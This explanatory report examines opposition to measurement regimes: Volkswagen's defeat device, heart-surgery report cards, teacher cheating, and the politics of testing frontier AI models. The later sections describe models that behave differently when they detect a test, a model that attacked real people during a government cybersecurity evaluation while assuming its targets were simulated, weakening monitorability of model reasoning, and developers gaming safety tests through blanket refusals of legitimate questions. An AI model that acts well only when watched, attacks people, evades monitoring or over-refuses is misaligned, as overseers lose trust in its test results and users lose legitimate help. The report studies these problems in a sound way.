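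Better preparation might have prevented some of the opposition. Maine introduced its tests in 1994 with little or no publicity, and its governor cancelled them after protests. Drivers had faced long waits, and some believed the state was testing cars to spare factories from stricter controls. Georgia hired an advertising agency to explain its inspections, and 76% of consumers in a later survey thought the programme was doing a good job. But Georgia also let garages take part, so advertising alone may not explain its success.

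### A limit that applied only in the laboratory

European carmakers had much less trouble with approval tests, because they knew exactly what the test would involve. Until 2017 a technician put the car on rollers in a warm laboratory and drove it for about 20 minutes, following the same gentle pattern of speeds every time. From September 2014, the Euro 6 standard limited new diesel models to 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre (mg/km) in this test.

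In October 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, combined road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars and found that they averaged about seven times the limit, or roughly 560 mg/km. The British government later tested Euro 6 diesels and found that they averaged about six times the limit. Carmakers could produce much of this gap between test and road emissions without cheating, by designing engines to run cleanly under the test's mild conditions and paying less attention to cold weather, hills and hard acceleration.

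Volkswagen went further and installed a "defeat device", software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. It worked roughly as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software read sensors that the car already had, such as those for speed, steering, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.
2. It compared the distance travelled with the distance expected at that moment in an official test. In the European test, for example, a car covers about one kilometre in the first 195 seconds. A car in traffic will rarely match the test's whole pattern, and its driver will also turn the steering wheel, which stays almost still on rollers.
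3. While the readings matched a test, the software kept the emission controls fully on.
4. When they stopped matching, it switched to a different setting for ordinary driving and let NOx rise.

A case note, *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, describes one Volkswagen Golf with two settings, Mode 1 for the laboratory and Mode 0 for the road. Running the emissions controls fully all the time would have worn out parts sooner or used more of the fluid that breaks down NOx, and customers would have noticed the extra servicing. Repeating the same laboratory test more accurately would not have caught the cheating, and the same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

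### Three cars and a portable analyser

The ICCT wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean on the road, and expected to find good examples in the United States, where the NOx limit was stricter. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars there. They put a portable analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove through cities, on motorways and up mountains. One car, a Volkswagen Passat, went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

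The results, published in May 2014, showed that Volkswagen's Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit on the road, and its Passat 5 to 20 times. The ICCT had hoped to find low emissions from both. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit was achievable and the measuring equipment was probably not at fault. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in a Californian government laboratory.

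Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but Californian officials retested them and still found high emissions. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the company's 2016 diesels. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. On 18 September the EPA formally accused the company of breaking the law. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. The agency also told all carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported.

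The university's study cost less than $100,000. Within a year of the EPA's accusation, Volkswagen had agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on car buybacks, repairs and related measures in the United States. The engineers didn't need the company's permission, since anyone could buy or rent its cars and measure the exhaust. But only regulators could force Volkswagen to explain the results, because they could keep its next models off the market.

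### How far over the limit may a car go?

The European Commission had been preparing a road test for several years before the scandal, and national officials had approved an early version without binding limits in May 2015. After the scandal broke that September, few people argued in public for relying on laboratory tests alone. Carmakers and their allies instead bargained over how much a car could emit on the road and when the rule would start.

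The bargaining centred on the conformity factor, by which regulators multiply the laboratory limit to get the road limit, as DieselNet's *EU court rejects "excessively high" RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains. The Commission first proposed a factor of about 1.6, falling to 1.2. The car industry lobbied for a higher one, as The Brussels Times' *European court backs Brussels over diesel emission limits* reported, and governments of several carmaking countries supported it. In October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's accusation, national officials agreed on 2.1 for new models from September 2017 and 1.5 from January 2020. The Commission lowered the second figure to 1.43 before it took effect, and in 2023 it introduced a factor of 1.1.

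The table shows what these factors mean for a diesel car driven 15,000 kilometres a year.

| | Multiple of the limit | NOx per kilometre | NOx per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory limit | 1 | 80 mg | 1.2 kg |
| Average on the road, ICCT 2014 | About 7 | About 560 mg | 8.4 kg |
| Road limit, new models from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg | 2.5 kg |
| Road limit as agreed for 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg | 1.8 kg |
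| Road limit, new models from 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg | 1.3 kg |

These figures could support either side. A car emitting 168 mg/km produced more than twice the 80 mg/km limit, but it was 70% cleaner than the average diesel in the ICCT's tests. Carmakers needed time to redesign engines, and portable analysers are less precise than laboratory ones.

Measurement error cannot justify the whole allowance, though. Suppose a car measured 150 mg/km on the road, and the analyser could read up to 30% too high. The true figure would still be at least 115 mg/km, well over the limit, yet the car would pass under the 2017 rule. In a further concession, carmakers could keep selling models approved before September 2017 for another two years without those models passing the road test.

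Green members of the European Parliament tried to block the deal, but their objection failed in February 2016 by 317 votes to 323. Greens/EFA's *Ruling stops license to pollute* accuses the Commission of weakening the limits.

### The cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued the Commission, arguing that it had no right to loosen a limit that the European Parliament and national governments had set in law. Their mayors saw the case as a way to protect public health, according to *The General Court of the European Union upholds action brought by cities* (2018), a statement from C40, a network of large cities.

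The cities won their case in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) explains that the 80 mg/km limit was an essential part of the law, so the Commission could not change it while working out the details of a test. The judges accepted that technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but said the gap between the limits was so large that nobody could know whether a car met the standard. They kept the looser limits in force for at least a year so that legislators could replace them.

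Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, according to Reuters' *EU court rejects cities' bid to curb car emissions* (2022). ACEA, the European carmakers' association, joined the case on their side. In January 2022 the EU's highest court overturned the ruling the cities had won. The regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they could not challenge it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022). The court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to loosen the limit.

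Paris, Brussels and Madrid had claimed that they were directly affected because EU law stopped them from keeping approved cars off their streets. They lost their case against the test because the judges found that cities could restrict these cars locally to protect the environment, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. The ruling gave the cities clearer authority to do so. In November 2022 the same court allowed Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, to challenge the official approval of a Volkswagen software update in the German courts.

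### Euro 7 and the American rules of 2025 and 2026

Seven years after the scandal, carmakers openly opposed stricter limits in the EU's next standard, Euro 7. In November 2022 the Commission proposed to cut the diesel limit from 80 to 60 mg/km, the existing limit for petrol cars, and to make the road test cover harsher conditions. ACEA estimated that Euro 7 would add about €2,000 to the cost of making a car, several times the Commission's figure. It also argued that carmakers should spend the money on electric cars, since the EU had agreed to end sales of new combustion cars in 2035. Eight governments, including France and Italy, opposed new exhaust limits.

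Opponents prevented a stricter limit for cars. The final regulation, adopted in 2024, kept the limit at 80 mg/km, but it also kept the road test under its existing conditions. It added limits on particles from brakes and minimum standards for how long electric-car batteries last. It applies to new models from 29 November 2026, more than a year later than the Commission had proposed, and to all new cars from 29 November 2027.

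Congress and the Trump administration have weakened California's power to set stricter rules than the rest of the country. In June 2025 the president signed a resolution cancelling federal permission for the state's tighter NOx rules for new heavy trucks. The EPA also refused to approve California's inspections of trucks from other states, according to Overdrive's *California 'smog check' rule 'discriminates' against out-of-state truckers*. The agency objected that approval would make the rule enforceable against truck owners nationwide.

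Emissions tests for ordinary cars have continued and even spread. Texas stopped requiring safety inspections for most private cars in January 2025 but kept emissions tests in its most polluted counties. In March 2025 the EPA approved extending the tests to Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, by 7 November 2026 (NOLN, *Texas to Expand Vehicle Inspection and Maintenance Requirements in San Antonio Area*, 2025).

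The Huffines Liberty Foundation (2026), a Texan campaign group, calls the tests a burden on drivers' finances and liberty and notes that 95% of vehicles pass at the first attempt. The tests can still be useful at that pass rate, because a small share of cars causes most of the pollution, but it strengthens the case for testing fewer of the cars that are likely to pass. The foundation proposes exempting cars up to eight years old, as far as federal law allows.

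## When are objections to a new measure right?

Hospitals, teachers and carmakers had something to lose from measurement, so they had reason to look for faults in it. Some of the faults they found were real, such as gaps in HCFA's billing records and teachers' ratings being based on small classes. Opponents of a new measure most often argue that it will harm the people it is meant to help, that organisations will game it, that it will expose secrets, or that officials should settle the standards first.

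### Did heart surgery report cards harm patients?

Critics of New York's reports on bypass surgery said the reports would lead surgeons to turn away very sick patients. Risk adjustment is supposed to prevent this by giving surgeons credit for difficult cases. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why it may not. Surgeons can see things that a database misses, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by operating mainly on those. A few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a run of good luck brings a much smaller reward.

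A falling death rate can conceal worse care, as an invented example shows. A hospital operates on 800 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die, and 200 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. That makes 36 deaths in 1,000 operations, or 3.6%. The next year, with the same mix of patients, it turns away half of the high-risk group, and 20% of those turned away die without surgery. The hospital's death rate falls to 2.9%, or 26 deaths in 900 operations, but total deaths among the 1,000 patients rise from 36 to 46.

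Dranove and colleagues studied people who had heart attacks, because a study of only those who had the operation would miss the extra deaths. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one, but they can usually choose who gets a bypass. The researchers used Medicare records of about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients and 970,000 elderly bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which introduced report cards in the early 1990s, with changes in other states. They judged how ill patients already were by hospital spending on each patient in the previous year.

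| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

Bypass patients in the two states had become healthier, although heart attack patients had not. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from 13.1%, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Patients who had been in hospital were sicker, and they also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon.

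These sicker patients did worse afterwards. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than those of healthier patients (the overall rate was 9.4%), and their repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points more (the overall rate was 5.5%). Healthier patients gained very little from their extra operations, and hospital spending on the average heart attack patient rose by about 4%. The effect on deaths was less certain, with a rise of 0.8 points among sicker patients in one version of the analysis and no significant rise in the other.

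Earlier studies of New York had credited the report cards with dramatic improvements. Dranove and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at bypass patients, whose one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point. They attributed the fall to healthier patients rather than better surgery. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a motive to say this, but 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, agreed that severely ill patients had become harder to place with a surgeon.

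Only two states had report cards of this kind, so some other change in heart care there could explain part of the result. When the researchers compared the two states with three of their neighbours, the harm to sicker patients still appeared, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. The data cover at most the first four years, which gave weak surgeons little time to improve or stop operating. One benefit was that teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, began to treat a sicker mix of heart attack patients. The blog Healthcare Economist (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that found both patient selection and better care when report cards are public. The evidence that surgeons avoided sick patients is therefore stronger than the evidence that report cards do harm in the long run.

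Dranove and colleagues suggested reporting on everyone who has an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that a hospital could not improve its score by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness. The study found no robust sign that doctors there had shifted surgery towards healthier patients, and heart failure rates fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. This is weak support for the redesign, since both states used billing data and California's reports began in the last year of the study.

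An AI developer could score well on a test of dangerous biology by training its model to refuse almost any question about viruses, including those from doctors, which would be similar to turning away sick patients. The state AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether this happens. Testers could discourage it by also counting how often a model refuses legitimate requests, so the objection is a reason to measure more.

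### Cheating teachers and models that recognise tests

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to track. This became known as Campbell's law. Surgeons can improve their results by avoiding sick patients without breaking any rules, but some teachers broke rules to improve theirs.

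By the early 2000s, American teachers' pay and jobs could depend on test scores. In California, a teacher could earn a bonus of up to $25,000 for large gains, and in other states the whole staff of a persistently failing school might have to reapply for their jobs, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect teachers and administrators in Chicago who altered pupils' answer sheets. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. Two pupils guessing at random among four options have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching on six questions in a row. Pupils who have had the same lessons will match more often than that, so a single match doesn't prove cheating.

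*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. An earlier version of the work, reported by The Chicago Reporter, put the figure at about 2% between 1993 and 1999, or about 700 cases, and found that cheating accounted for no more than a tenth of the city's gains in test scores. Cheating increased when the city began to put low-scoring schools on probation. For *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), the city retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method for detecting cheating had flagged, while other classrooms largely kept their earlier gains.

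Opponents of school testing were therefore right that high stakes lead to cheating. But the cheating was limited, and investigators could find it with statistics and a second test. These methods cannot catch teachers who spend the year drilling pupils on likely questions, which is legal and probably much more common. Jacob and Levitt also warned that incentive systems with sharp cut-offs are especially likely to produce such behaviour. An AI law that blocks any model above a certain score would give developers more reason to game the test than a law that only requires them to publish their score.

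AI adds a difficulty that schools did not have, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It may do so by picking up clues that nobody meant it to use, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write a defeat device. In July 2026 a model called Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, the model's developer, disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

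Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model appears to believe the setting is fake.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that dangerous ones detect the test and behave well 80% of the time. Then 98 models pass, and eight of them are dangerous. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%, while a failure raises it to 100%.

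Testers can look for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. European regulators dealt with defeat devices partly by testing cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to watch models in ordinary use, which also depends on being able to monitor them.

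The gaming objection is therefore stronger for AI than it was for schools. It justifies not treating a pass as proof of safety, but it is a poor reason to prefer voluntary testing to compulsory testing, since a model can recognise either kind of test.

### Secrets and the missing evidence

AI developers have a stronger confidentiality objection to evaluation than hospitals have to publishing death rates. Competitors can't learn a hospital's methods from its death rate, but a thorough evaluation of an AI developer can involve training methods and unpublished results that its competitors would like to see.

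METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers when this happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material included estimates of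 algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

Outside evaluations do not always lose this much. METR said that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Commercial secrets and hazardous information need different treatment. A leaked commercial secret costs its owner money and may benefit customers by increasing competition, while leaked instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon could hurt anyone. Anthropic's redactions are hard to classify because a method that speeds up AI research is valuable to rivals, but spreading it could also endanger the public if very fast progress is dangerous. A company interested only in its profits could give the same explanation, so readers can't tell from the explanation alone which concern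 came first.

On 27 November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". In a letter of the same title sent that day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

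Confidential disclosure would meet most of the commercial objection, because rivals would not see the material. It works less well for hazardous information, because each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to have a report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

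METR could do this work only because Anthropic gave it access. Bot Mutiny reports that a check was planned on how Anthropic divides computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access by criticising redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still disagreed with the company. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor with a legal right to see unredacted files, as Illinois will require from 2028, would depend less on the developer's goodwill. The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads the evidence, but a much weaker reason to let the developer choose those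 readers.

### Should standards come first?

The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American businesses, told New York City Council in October 2026 that officials should set standards before enforcing them. The council was considering a package of AI bills, several of which required companies to meet standards that officials had not yet written. Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the Chamber, said that businesses could not work out their duties or costs under such rules. One bill required outside validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system, and Tomkowitz objected that it did not adequately distinguish between levels of risk. Both objections are fair, because a company cannot prepare for an undefined test and an invoice-sorting tool does not need the same scrutiny as a frontier model.

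Some existing measures of AI risk are also poor. METR's May 2026 review covered the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research done by AI. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It would be unreasonable to fine a company based on such a survey.

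But METR could identify these faults only because Anthropic had run the survey and let outsiders examine it. By the autumn, METR was working with the company's internal data. Similarly, New York's health department improved its surgeon ratings after a newspaper published them. If the department had waited for a method that surgeons accepted, it might never have published anything.

Learning through use can cause harm. In the July incident, an AISI test revealed weaknesses that planning had missed, but it did so by exposing uninvolved people to an attack. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it was able to resume most of its evaluations by the start of October.

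Governments can avoid part of this problem by requiring measurement first and adding penalties later, once everyone has seen how the measure works. That would satisfy the Chamber's demand for standards before enforcement, but not a demand for standards before any measurement. The second demand could delay a law indefinitely, because developers hold much of the data that officials need to write the standards.

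Tomkowitz also said that a majority of small businesses in New York were concerned about coping with a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. Their concern doesn't show how much the laws would cost them, and most of them do not train frontier models. Older regulations provide better evidence that fixed costs hurt small organisations. In Pennsylvania, small garages faced much higher costs per test than large ones, and small hospitals faced much higher costs per patient than large ones.

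The objection is therefore strong against a law that puts the same duties on every company that uses AI. It is much weaker against the state laws on frontier models, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. If such an assessment cost $1 million, including the developer's own time, that would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the threshold. A full audit would cover more questions and cost more, but it would have to cost $5 million to reach 1%.

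### How to recognise stalling

An objection is more likely to be right if the objector proposes another measure that could still produce an embarrassing result. Dranove and colleagues proposed one that would still name hospitals with high death rates but would remove the reward for refusing to operate. The Chamber wanted to replace compulsory approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework" for high-risk uses. Its proposal is harder to judge because it did not specify who would make the assessment or whether anyone outside the company would see it.

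People can also use an objection to one government power to argue against a weaker one. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Loesel (2026) opposes requiring government sign-off before a model's release. He points to China, which made platforms register their algorithms in 2022, added security assessments for generative AI in 2023, and later withheld approval until officials were satisfied with a model's ideology. This is a serious reason to fear a government veto. Loesel proposes voluntary testing by CAISI instead, but the Chinese example does not explain why testing without a veto should be voluntary. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, also distrusts White House review, and instead proposes independent laboratories at universities and non-profits, funded by government and philanthropy.

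It also helps to see whether objectors drop their opposition once someone answers their complaint. English teachers ended their boycott after ministers reduced the work, whereas the Cleveland Clinic left even though the programme's staff had answered its complaint about the risk model. A second complaint is not proof of bad faith, because people can have several good reasons for objecting. But an objector who cannot say what would be acceptable probably does not want the measure at all.

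Requests for a delay or a trial are easier to judge if they come with an end date and a question to settle. Medicare published its star ratings after a short delay, but Texas suspended its emissions tests and then cancelled them. The terms of a fair trial would specify beforehand what result would justify keeping the measure, so that neither side could change its criteria after seeing the scores.

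An objection is also more likely to be right when people with nothing to lose from the measure agree with it. The criticism of HCFA's figures was more believable because hospitals with low death rates shared it. But an objector who is plainly stalling may still be right about the facts, and officials who ignore a sound criticism because of who made it will end up with a worse measure.

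## Who gains and who loses from mandatory testing of frontier AI models?

Olson's theory predicts that a few developers facing large losses will organise against a testing law, while the public, which has more to gain in total, will not. In 2026 the people who run and finance AI companies did spend heavily on politics, but on both sides.

### The groups and their interests

| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss |
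|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Rivals must match safety work the leaders already do | The heaviest duties, and the most revenue at risk from delay |
| Developers trying to catch up | A good result could win over cautious customers | A poor comparison with the leaders |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Evidence that a model is safe to publish | A bad result could stop a release altogether |
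| Investors | Less risk of a disaster that hurts the whole industry | Lower or later returns |
| Chipmakers | Some extra demand for computing | Slower growth in orders |
| Businesses that use AI | Better information about what they buy | Higher prices and later access |
| Auditors and evaluators | Paid work and a legal right of access | Blame for a model they passed |
| Safety and consumer groups | Evidence to campaign with | A weak test that reassures people wrongly |
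| Unions | Warning of job losses, if the tests cover them | Attention moves away from jobs |
| The public | Lower risk of serious harm | Later access to useful products |

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It argued that without a common rule, competition would push developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. OpenAI, which wanted fewer overlapping rules, had asked California's governor in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had already done.

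Developers trying to catch up have been warier. In July 2025 xAI agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code but called other parts harmful to innovation, and Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainty.

Meta had also built its reputation on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can fix or withdraw it after a bad test, but a company that releases the weights cannot recall downloaded copies. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a careful tester has to measure what the model can do without them. An open-weight model can therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in November 2025 that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence".

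The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating its development. This approach would spare the companies the firm invests in from testing before release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia later signed the voluntary federal accord.

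Businesses that buy AI would benefit from knowing which models are reliable, but their lobby, the US Chamber of Commerce, has concentrated on rules that would make buyers pay for validation. Independent audits would also create work for the small auditing field, which includes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who launched an institute in January 2026 to promote such audits of frontier developers.

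Safety groups disagree about how much testing can achieve. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of banning training runs above a set amount of computing. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a company that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. Testing a finished model would come too late to prevent that.

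Unions have less at stake in current state laws than their interest in AI suggests. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, published an AI agenda in October 2025 that centred on collective bargaining, jobs and workplace surveillance. The state laws require developers to plan for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a model could pass every test for these risks and still replace much of a workforce. Consumer advocates have also campaigned on other issues. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the public despises the building of data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

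### How a developer can lose

The direct cost of staff and audits is probably a developer's smallest concern. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Leaked know-how could cost a developer far more, which helps to explain why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence.

Test records can also help people who sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release a model before a rival did. If a law required a fixed set of tests, plaintiffs could search the results for what the developer knew and when. The results would also help a developer that had tested carefully and found nothing. If no law requires a test, a cautious lawyer may prefer that the company not run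 it.

A public comparison would hurt some developers and help others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded companies' safety practices in July 2025. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The institute chose the criteria, so the grades partly reflect its views. But if an official table showed similar results, Anthropic could use it to win customers from Meta.

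Developers may also oppose a mild law because they expect a stricter one to follow. They have some reason to expect this, since California required disclosure in September 2025 and Illinois had added a compulsory audit within a year. A company that could easily afford to comply with California's law might still have fought it to prevent one like Illinois's.

### What would a month's delay cost?

Delay is the largest loss that outsiders can estimate. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That is about $55 million a day. A late release does not put all of this at risk, because customers keep paying for the existing models. A simple estimate is

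loss = days of waiting × daily revenue × share of revenue that depends on the new model.

Nobody outside the company knows the last figure, so the table tries three values.

| Days of waiting | 5% of revenue | 10% of revenue | 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $19 million | $38 million | $77 million |
| 30 | $82 million | $164 million | $329 million |
| 90 | $247 million | $493 million | $986 million |

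Compliance costs much less than delay. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that under the proposed AI Act, a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. If 10% of OpenAI's revenue depends on the new model, a two-hour delay would cost it more than €330,000. The study was about high-risk products such as recruitment software, and testing a frontier model costs more. But even a $10 million-a-year testing programme would cost OpenAI only about as much as two days of delay.

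The actual loss may be smaller than the table shows, since some customers would buy a month later and the table counts revenue, not profit. It could also be larger if a rival released a similar model during the wait. If that rival took customers worth 2% of yearly revenue, OpenAI would lose $400 million in revenue over the following year. This risk mostly disappears if every developer has to wait equally long, although a foreign rival outside the law might not have to.

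Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to oppose any rule that makes them wait for permission, but a much weaker one to oppose tests that run alongside development. None of the three state laws requires a developer to wait for an official's approval. Some critics of required approval have no revenue at stake. An article on the website of Encode, an AI safety group, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, as saying that approval before release would create "a false sense of security". He argued that laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a technology with so many uses. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, also wanted monitoring to continue after release.

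### Do leading developers want rules to burden their rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree partly because their beliefs differ. Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 over AI safety (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). But their business positions differ too. Anthropic has had a published safety framework since 2023, so a law requiring one adds little to what it already does. It also sells mostly to businesses, which may pay more for a model they trust.

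In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that it had backed a law exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would oppose exempting them, or ask for paperwork with high fixed costs. Anthropic supported the exemption, which counts against the charge that it wanted to burden small rivals. But its most dangerous rivals are large. SB 53 covers Meta and xAI, which had to change more than Anthropic did to comply, so Anthropic could expect to gain a competitive advantage over them even if it cared only about safety.

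Anthropic's stated reason for supporting SB 53 is also consistent with both motives. If safety work is expensive, even a company that sincerely wants to do it will want its competitors to bear the same expense. Supporting a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Its record is mixed. It let METR study its research in unusual depth, but kept control of what METR could publish. In 2024 it asked California to soften an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and gave only tentative support to the amended version. A company interested only in safety might have done the same if it thought the original bill was badly designed.

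Opponents' motives deserve the same scrutiny. Leading the Future, the largest opposing political group, says it wants national standards and safeguards in place of state ones. That would be easier to believe if it named a compulsory federal test it would accept. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the group's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, a description opponents can use against almost any rule.

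### Two networks and one primary

Both sides organised through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). These were personal gifts, so they do not show what OpenAI wanted as a company. By April 2026 the network had announced more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

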